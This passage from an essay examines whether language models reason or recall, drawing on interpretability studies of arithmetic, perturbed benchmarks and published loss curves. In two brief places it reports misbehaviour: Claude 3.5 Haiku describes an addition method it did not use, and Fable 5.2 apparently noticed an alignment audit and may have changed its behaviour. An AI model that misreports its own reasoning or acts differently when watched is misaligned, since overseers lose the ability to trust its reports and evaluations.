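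3. **It compares the result with every possible answer.** Each answer gets a score, the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The score is 1 for 13, which lies at exactly 69/113, and lower for all other answers.
4. **It combines several circles.** On this circle, 21 lies right next to 13 and scores 0.998, which is too close. The network therefore uses five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 parts of 113. If all five count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets only about 1.4.

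Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the network's calculation. The predictions got much worse when they removed any of the five circles, but improved when they removed everything except the circles, which reduced the loss by 70%.

Once researchers knew the network's method, they could go back through the training checkpoints and measure how well the network did with only the five circles and how well it did without them.

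| Passes through the training problems | Inside the network | Training problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises answers and doesn't use the circles | Accuracy rises to 100% | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method gradually forms and takes over | Stays at 100% | Still mostly wrong |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade | Stays at 100% | Accuracy suddenly rises to nearly 100% |

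Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network had already built the circle method by the time its test score jumped, after 8,000 passes with no apparent progress. The score had stayed low because the memorised answers were still interfering on new problems.

The network stopped memorising because of weight decay, a common training setting that constantly pushes parameters towards zero. Both solutions fit the training problems, but the circle method needs smaller parameters. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never generalised. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the idea that the two solutions compete led researchers to predict effects they then confirmed. One is "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising when it continues training on too few examples.

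*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from memorisation to "principled understanding". This change is the clearest case of a network learning a rule that nobody gave it. Training on examples can therefore produce general methods, which is an important part of the case for scaling.

However, the rule extends only to new pairs of the same 113 numbers, and the network has no way to handle a 114th. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The network had one task, saw almost a third of all possible problems, and went through them thousands of times. A language model learns many tasks at once, and it sees only a tiny fraction of all possible arguments, most of those only rarely.

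A large model might not go through this sequence. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, the delay disappeared, and performance on training and new problems improved together. Networks can also learn different methods for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two methods, the "Clock" described above and a less familiar one called "Pizza". *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) reports that a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary addition splits the problem by digit and works on the digits in parallel, but does badly on one rare kind of sum.

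### How large language models do arithmetic

Studies of arithmetic in large language models give more mixed evidence. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models with roughly 6 to 70 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. A neuron is a single unit in the network that becomes active for certain inputs. For each operation, such as addition, the 200 or so most important neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to get most answers right.

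In Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 91% of these neurons followed a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron becomes active because the answer is between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. If another neuron favours answers ending in 8, the two together most favour 158, 168 and 178, and a few more such rules could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", something between memorising answers and using an algorithm.

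If each rule matters only for certain problems, removing it should mainly affect those problems. Removing one type of rule at a time lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The model could often still answer correctly without the removed rules because several others led to the same answer.

Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics were already present at the first of these checkpoints and gradually approached their final form. At every checkpoint, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. So there was no sign of the change that Nanda and colleagues saw, in which a general method replaces an earlier solution. The model could have memorised sums before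 step 23,000, but after that it only refined its heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes to training or architecture, which would count against narrow scaling.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also combines partial answers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, at about 92. The other works out the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described a method it hadn't used, the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

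The last-digit path is more general than a set of stored sums. The part that combines 6 and 9 is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next number is the end time of a measurement, and in academic citations, where the year of publication depends on the journal's volume number. The expression "6 + 9" doesn't appear in either context. When Anthropic's researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9 in a citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of 9 + 9.

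Other researchers have found circles like those of the small network in three mid-sized language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, reports that these models represent numbers as a kind of helix and add them with a version of the Clock method. The helix is like a spiral staircase where the height gives the approximate size of a number and the position around the stairs gives its last digit.

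The most detailed study from 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, calculates 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six places around it. It does the same for weekdays and hours. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains that the model spreads the sum over several circles, which separately record that 14 is even, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4.

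Just 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in one layer, do much of this work for all the tasks. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. With only these 28 left in that layer, accuracy was still 86%. The researchers then copied the model's internal result for 6 + 8 into unrelated questions about months. The model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right.

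These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Together with neurons for the other remainders, a neuron that is active whenever a sum is a multiple of 5 marks a position on a circle, though alone it looks like an isolated rule of thumb. Feucht and colleagues found that such groups combine to indicate the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such features but consider them only part of the mechanism. One way to tell a procedure from a collection of good guesses is to check whether the rules cover every case. Llama's 95% accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 suggests that its rules are extensive but incomplete or imprecise, because a complete procedure would get every sum right.

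Arithmetic partly supports the claim that language models learn abstractions, since Llama applies the same mechanism to numbers, months and hours. However, the mechanism depends on the size of the numbers. When the researchers copied a sum of 14 from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114, perhaps because questions about months never involve hundreds. Llama also converts sums back to months unreliably. In 63% of the tests where it gave the wrong month, it had still calculated the correct sum. Asked which month is twenty months after October, it might reach 30 and then fail to convert that to June. It was also surprisingly bad at explicit modular arithmetic with 7, 12 or 24, although it can usually name the right weekday, month or hour.

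Some of these mechanisms also appear in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B that track the last digit and the tens digit of a sum, as in Claude. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) finds that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention layers pass information along and the other layers combine it, while weaker models show no such division. Neither result isolates the effect of scale, because the models also differ in other ways.

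*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that saying a model understands something makes a claim about its internal organisation. For logic, the equivalent of Llama's 28 neurons would be a mechanism that derives "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", whatever the text is about. None of these studies looked for one. The models they examined are also much smaller or older than the systems that produced the proofs of 2026, and outsiders can't inspect the internals of those systems because their developers haven't released them.

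## Tests that separate reasoning from recall

The main rival to the scaling hypothesis is the recall account, according to which larger models score better because they have stored more examples and more templates (solution patterns with gaps for names and numbers). This is plausible because benchmark questions circulate on the web with their answers, and because the heuristics that researchers found inside models get most sums right without a complete method of addition. Researchers test the recall account by changing the problems they give a model, which doesn't require looking inside it.

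Recall and reasoning should lead to different results when someone changes the problem:

| Change to the problem | A model with stored answers | A model with stored templates | A model with a general procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problem of a familiar type | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| New names and numbers | Fails | Mostly succeeds | Succeeds |
| Unusual or irrelevant detail | Fails | Applies the usual template anyway | Allows for the detail |
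| Greater length | Fails | Fails beyond familiar lengths | Succeeds, apart from occasional slips |
| Improbable answer | Fails | Gives a more familiar answer | Succeeds as often as before |

A real model can store some answers, use templates for common problems and work out the rest, so the size of a drop in accuracy matters more than whether there is one.

### New school problems

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, became so popular that many models had probably seen parts of it in training. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from a language model. The new problems were about as difficult as the old ones. People solved an average of 4.4 of them in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K. When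 people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they were right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size did worse on them, but the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved over half of the new problems, so memorized answers explained only a small part of its score.

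Contamination explains some of the drops. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test tended to lose more accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.36. But one of the models whose accuracy dropped most gave that text a fairly low probability. Its developers had used a second model to score its reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the scores leaked information about the right solutions. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training text, yet their accuracy barely dropped.

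Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no sign of overfitting. If larger models were better only because they had stored more answers, they should have lost the most on new problems. Mistral's developers may have removed test questions from the model's training data, but they are unlikely to have done so for that model alone. This one case weakly suggests that greater size made stored answers less important. The models may still rely on memorized solution templates, because the new problems need the same short chains of arithmetic as the old ones. GSM1k therefore tests logic only in the limited sense of whether a model usually reaches the right conclusion.

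### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions. One problem asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute at first and $0.50 after ten minutes, or $31 in total. The longest version adds a further price cut after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the price to $18. A last set contains details that look relevant but don't affect the answer. These are some of the results, in percent:

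| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and only imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The drops with new names and numbers are poor evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the experiment on 20 of the openly available models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and once the researchers allowed for this, the change remained significant in only four. Only two models seemed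 to rely purely on learned patterns. The other models may still have had small drops, which 100 original problems are too few to detect. If a model is right 85% of the time, its score on 100 problems has a margin of error of about seven points.

The extra conditions nearly halved Gemma's accuracy but had no clear effect on o1-preview. Some language models therefore had difficulty with a few more steps, but not all did. OpenAI had trained o1-preview to reason at length, so its result supports broad scaling more than narrow scaling.

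Irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of every model tested. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The right answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail usually didn't help.

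This result fits the template account best. However, schoolbooks rarely include useless numbers, so a reader could reasonably assume that the five kiwis matter. The rest of o1-mini's solution was correct. Its mistake was in interpreting the problem, which is part of everyday reasoning but not of logic in the narrow sense.

Newer models still show some of these weaknesses. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) reports that trivial changes, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5", made three widely used models change their answers on 29% to 45% of problems.

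Familiar facts also help models reason. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that required reasoning about the text. All nine models did significantly worse when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. The significant drops on arithmetic questions were 5 to 7 percentage points, so recall contributed to the scores but did not account for most of them. This test comes close to measuring the more demanding sense of logic, in which a rule should work equally well whatever the names are.

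### Improbable answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, based their tests on how developers train language models. A system that has learned to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. It should also do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones.

GPT-4 used both reasoning and recall. When asked to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% if it wasn't. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

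In another task, GPT-4 had to decode a message by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With 13 places, the most common version of this cipher online, it correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With 12 places, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." This second answer is fluent and has the right number of words, but GPT-4 clearly did not decode the message letter by letter.

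A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview.

| Decoding a cipher | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 51% | 13% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 92% | 47% |

Accuracy rose greatly, but the gap between probable and improbable answers did not shrink. On rare versions of tasks, o1-preview did much better than its predecessors. For example, it formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, it again did better on the common versions. For some rare tasks, it needed a longer chain of thought to reach the same accuracy.

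A cipher has an exact procedure, and a model that applied it dependably would not need to guess what is probable. Guessing can be sensible when there is no such procedure, as when someone reads an unclear letter in a handwritten note by choosing the one that makes a word. These tests are therefore among the most direct evidence on whether a model has a procedure that works for any content, and in 2024 the best models only partly had one.

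### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) tested whether reasoning models could keep following a rule as the number of steps grew. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, where a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, and a simple rule determines each move.

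The models solved small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, or 255 moves. According to the summary in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they also wrote shorter chains of thought once the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues took the results as evidence that the models could not reliably apply a general method.

A model can collapse in this way even if it knows the method. If it gets 99% of moves right and can't correct its mistakes, it will complete 255 moves only 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues reply that DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, still collapsed when they made it always choose the most probable token. This removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the most probable token can be wrong, so errors can still add up over a long solution.

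Critics also objected to the design of the tests. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. Listing them would take over 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, more than the models could write in one response. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several leading models solved this case with very high accuracy when they could write a short program that prints the moves. The larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, were impossible to solve because the boat was too small.

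These objections explain part of the collapse, but not why models failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. The *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* suggests that such puzzles are harder than their length implies, because a player has to search among possible moves, whereas the Tower of Hanoi rule always gives the next move.

The two versions of the Tower of Hanoi test measure different abilities. Writing a program that solves the puzzle shows that a model can state the rule, though the model may only be recalling the program, since the solution is a standard programming exercise. Listing the moves tests whether the model can follow the rule, and the models of 2025 were much worse at that than at stating it.

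### Unpublished physics calculations

By late 2026, models had improved so much that school problems could no longer distinguish between the best ones. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 50 research problems that physicists had contributed, with unpublished answers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Each system could write and run programs and had one attempt at each problem, without hints.

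| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Recall clearly matters on these problems. Many depend on formulas from specialised papers, yet most systems did almost as well without web search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

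But remembering a formula was often not enough. One problem involves a black hole in four-dimensional spacetime, while the closest published paper works in five dimensions. Even with web search, Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as the template account predicts. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem, which required adapting the equations and solving the new ones numerically. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 made a template-like mistake, but only when it could search the web. It took its starting values from a related paper instead of using those given in the question.

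Some answers may have leaked, because a few of the experts had used AI tools to work on their problems. But leaks can't explain all of GPT-6 Astra's results. On several problems, the researchers first marked the model wrong and then found errors in the experts' own solutions. A model that had copied those solutions would have copied the errors too.

Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result to a new case. With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which was of a different kind. It required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other system solved it either. The results are strong evidence that the best models can carry out long, exact calculations on new cases, at least when they can use a computer, but weaker evidence on whether models can invent a technique.

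### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A model can solve research problems and still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ in surface details but need the same skill. The main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

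The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score. If a model had a 97% chance of being right on every try and its errors were independent, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual score was higher because the errors clustered on certain questions. Most groups with any failure had just one troublesome question, and different models often failed the same one. These models generally had the ability but failed to apply it to every version.

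However, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An AI judge classified the errors, so the figure is approximate, though a second judge put it at 72%. These errors are in the premises rather than the inference. A model that sees three steaming mugs where there are four will get the wrong number even if its logic is perfect. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model overall, scored 98.3% on mathematical and rule-following questions, even when all 16 of its answers had to be right.

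People and models also find different things hard. People were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. However, the final set contains only eight deduction questions. More reasoning helped models much more on symbolic questions than on visual ones. Reducing the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon lowered its score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Better vision might therefore raise the overall score a lot without any improvement in logic.

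Recall still causes some of the errors. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed the detail that made the question different, and either solved the well-known version of the puzzle or accepted a false premise. These errors make up less than 1% of all answers, but most of the questions have no well-known version, so the rate on altered puzzles could be much higher. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the scores don't show how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

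### What open problems rule out

A model can't have copied the disproof of the unit distance conjecture or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because neither existed yet. The best systems of 2026 therefore do more than recall stored answers. They are also unlikely to have relied on simple templates, since problems that could be solved by putting new numbers into a standard solution would not have stayed open for decades.

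The unit distance result probably recombined known methods, since it used existing tools from number theory. Defenders of the recall account can point to this, but recombination alone does not count against reasoning, because human mathematicians also build most proofs from known methods. The size of the pieces matters more. A model that can only join whole arguments it has seen together before has a large stock of templates. Logic consists of combining single steps, such as deriving "B" from "A" and "if A, then B", so a model that can combine such steps correctly in any order and on any subject is doing logic.

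The proofs of 2026 seem closer to the second case, because the models connected distant fields and developed long new arguments. But they don't show how reliably a model reasons, since Lean or human experts could reject its bad steps and developers mainly announce successes. They also can't show whether a model could invent a method it had never read about. A developer could test this by removing every trace of a known technique from the training text and checking whether the model rediscovers it.

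## How much of the improvement came from scale

Larger training runs, better training text, better network designs and post-training could all have improved language models, and developers changed all of them in the same years. Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much each contributed, because the leading companies kept the losses of their base models secret. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other.

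### Two records of pretraining loss

Pachocki gave the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all on the same sample of the company's own code. The code is private, so the models can't have memorised it from the web. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation with that model's developers, quotes them calling the code "a very good held out" and joking that a model is its loss on that code.

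机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' figures, gives most of the values below. The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the correct tokens.

| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
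| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The difference of seven percentage points between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra compounds with each token. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra gives the actual text a probability roughly 10⁶⁵ times as high as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki also matched losses to abilities, up to a model with a loss near 0.76 that produced new mathematics, but he did so after the abilities had appeared. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

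Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The exact speed-up is uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 10 times.

A straight line fits the earlier years poorly. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08, but o3, two years later, improved on GPT-4 by only 0.008. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. OpenAI's systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in that period.

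Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published in December, runs from Claude 1 to three unreleased models. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company used its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026, a rate of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 a year. Loss among released models therefore fell at most about one and a half times as fast after April as before, a much smaller change than OpenAI's sevenfold one. Among the three unreleased models, loss fell from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, equivalent to 0.052 a year, though three months is a short period to judge by.

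### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose, for illustration, that a passage takes 1,000 of the old tokens but 950 of the new ones. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 adds up to 910 over the passage. A model that predicted the passage equally well in new tokens would have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of almost 6%, even though it is less than 1% below GPT-4's 0.91.

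Some readers suspect that OpenAI didn't correct for this change. If they're right, the plateau before 2026 was less flat than it looks. But the change can't explain the steep fall within 2026 unless the company switched tokenizers again. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI admits the sample of held-out code is small.

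Larger training runs probably don't explain the whole fall in loss either. According to *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's convention was that each whole GPT number meant a hundredfold increase in compute, which would make GPT-4.5 about a tenfold step from GPT-4. That step lowered the loss by only 4%, while GPT-3's scaling law would give about 10%. To reach GPT-6.2 Astra's loss from GPT-4.5's by adding compute alone, OpenAI would have needed about 20 times as much compute if loss fell at the rate in GPT-3's law, or about 5,000 times as much if it fell at the rate of the GPT-4.5 step. Both rates are rough, since GPT-3's law describes web text and the change of tokens may distort the comparison with GPT-4. But no company could use 5,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, so unless the true multiple is close to 20, better methods and data must explain most of the fall from GPT-4.5's loss to Astra's.

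Another explanation is that ideas for better data and better designs could have accumulated, along with new hardware, until OpenAI used them together. Raschka recalls that in 2025 most of the attention went to reinforcement learning and to the software that lets models act as agents, while pretraining seemed boring. This explanation fits the timing well, because one would expect the plateau and the steep fall if a company neglected pretraining for a while and then returned to it.

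AI systems may also have sped up the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the public version as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material.

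This explanation fits the February bend less well. If AI assistance caused it, Anthropic's loss should have started to fall faster at about the same time, but its released models barely improved on this measure between April and August, though it had a better unreleased model by August. A backlog at OpenAI seems the more likely main cause, with help from AI growing later in the year. Of these explanations, only the hardware part of the backlog is a gain from scale. Better ideas that came from an AI system don't count as one, even if the system owed its own abilities to scale.

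### Equal loss, unequal ability

o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher on the capability index. It also scored higher than GPT-4.5, which predicted text better. Anthropic's figures include a similar case, scored on the company's own version of the index.

| Model | Date | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Late 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
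| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, yet the index rose by 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 points a year. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, when the loss also fell, the index rose by roughly 22 to 25 points a year. If post-training had kept adding 16 points a year, better pretraining would account for only about six to nine points of that yearly rise. This estimate is crude, because post-training may not have contributed at a constant rate. But it roughly agrees with Ivanov's estimate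 for open models, in which 52% of the yearly rise remained among models with equally good base models, with a confidence interval that reaches 75%.

The table also shows that falls in loss correspond only loosely to gains in ability. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5, with a loss only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 scored 4.8 points higher than Fable 5.1, but its loss fell by more than five times as much. The unreleased model from August predicted text better than Opus 5.5 but scored lower.

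Part of the looseness comes from the index. Epoch AI built a similar index for mathematics by assuming that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. The formula puts models on one scale, but a rise from 130 to 140 need not involve the same amount of new reasoning as a rise from 170 to 180.

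Loss can also mislead, because a model with a slightly lower loss isn't necessarily a better starting point for reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that changing how the learning rate is lowered at the end of pretraining, or adding a second training objective, can worsen the loss without making the model any worse after reinforcement learning.

Loss still matters. The most capable Claude model in the table also has the lowest loss. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models could do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss fell. Longer reasoning can't provide this benefit, because the models do these tasks without writing out any reasoning. The finding is some of the best recent evidence that better prediction itself brings new abilities.

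Better base models may also gain more from the same post-training. Anthropic post-trained four models at the same time, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the large Fable 5.2, and then audited them for misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions. Their misalignment scores fell as the base models got stronger, from 3.19 to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. Kaplan thinks stronger base models generalise better from post-training. He acknowledges that the evidence is preliminary, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested and may have changed its behaviour as a result. A comparison of gains in mathematics would be more direct evidence about logic.

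### When abilities began to improve faster

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration gives another way to compare loss with ability. It tracked four measures: the general capability index, the mathematics index, METR's time horizon and a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML. The time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked which best predicted the later ones.

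Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. Two separate trend lines described it best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models made a single jump when they appeared in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

OpenAI's loss was almost flat in 2024, when abilities began to improve faster. Loss did not begin to fall faster until 2026, more than a year later, and the capability index did not then speed up by nearly as large a factor. If better prediction were the main cause of new abilities throughout, the two should have changed pace together, or loss should have changed first. Developers need time to turn a better base model into a better product, so a delay could explain part of the mismatch in 2026, but it can't explain why abilities sped up first in 2024.

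### Dividing the gains of pretraining

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, used more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate the separate effects of compute and better algorithms on pretraining. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Even so, it attributed 60% to 95% of the performance gains to greater compute and the rest to better algorithms.

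The range is wide partly because some innovations help large models much more than small ones, so the credit each change gets depends on the order in which the changes are counted. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and, using new methods, another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the old methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the total improvement is equivalent to using ten times as much compute. But if the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, it could have matched the resulting model using the old methods and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

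| Order of counting | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Add the compute, then change the methods | 3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Change the methods, then add the compute | 4-fold | 2.5-fold |

Both rows multiply to ten, and both are valid. Ho and colleagues handled this with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. The average is fair in one sense, but it doesn't show what would have happened if only one factor had changed.

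Earlier estimates implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing the main innovations from small models, and found that those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other published innovations they surveyed added less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated gain unexplained.

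They found much of it by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew as both types received more compute. Extrapolating such differences to the largest models of 2023 brought the total to 6,930-fold, most of it due to the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For small models, algorithms had improved far more slowly than people thought.

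This result supports scaling because the transformer would have been a modest improvement if nobody had trained large models. It also weakens the case for scaling, because large LSTMs would have wasted much of the compute, and scale would have achieved far less without the new design. Branwen's strong hypothesis allows for exactly one such discovery, an architecture that scales. The history before 2023 fits that version better than one in which every step needed a new module.

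### Better text

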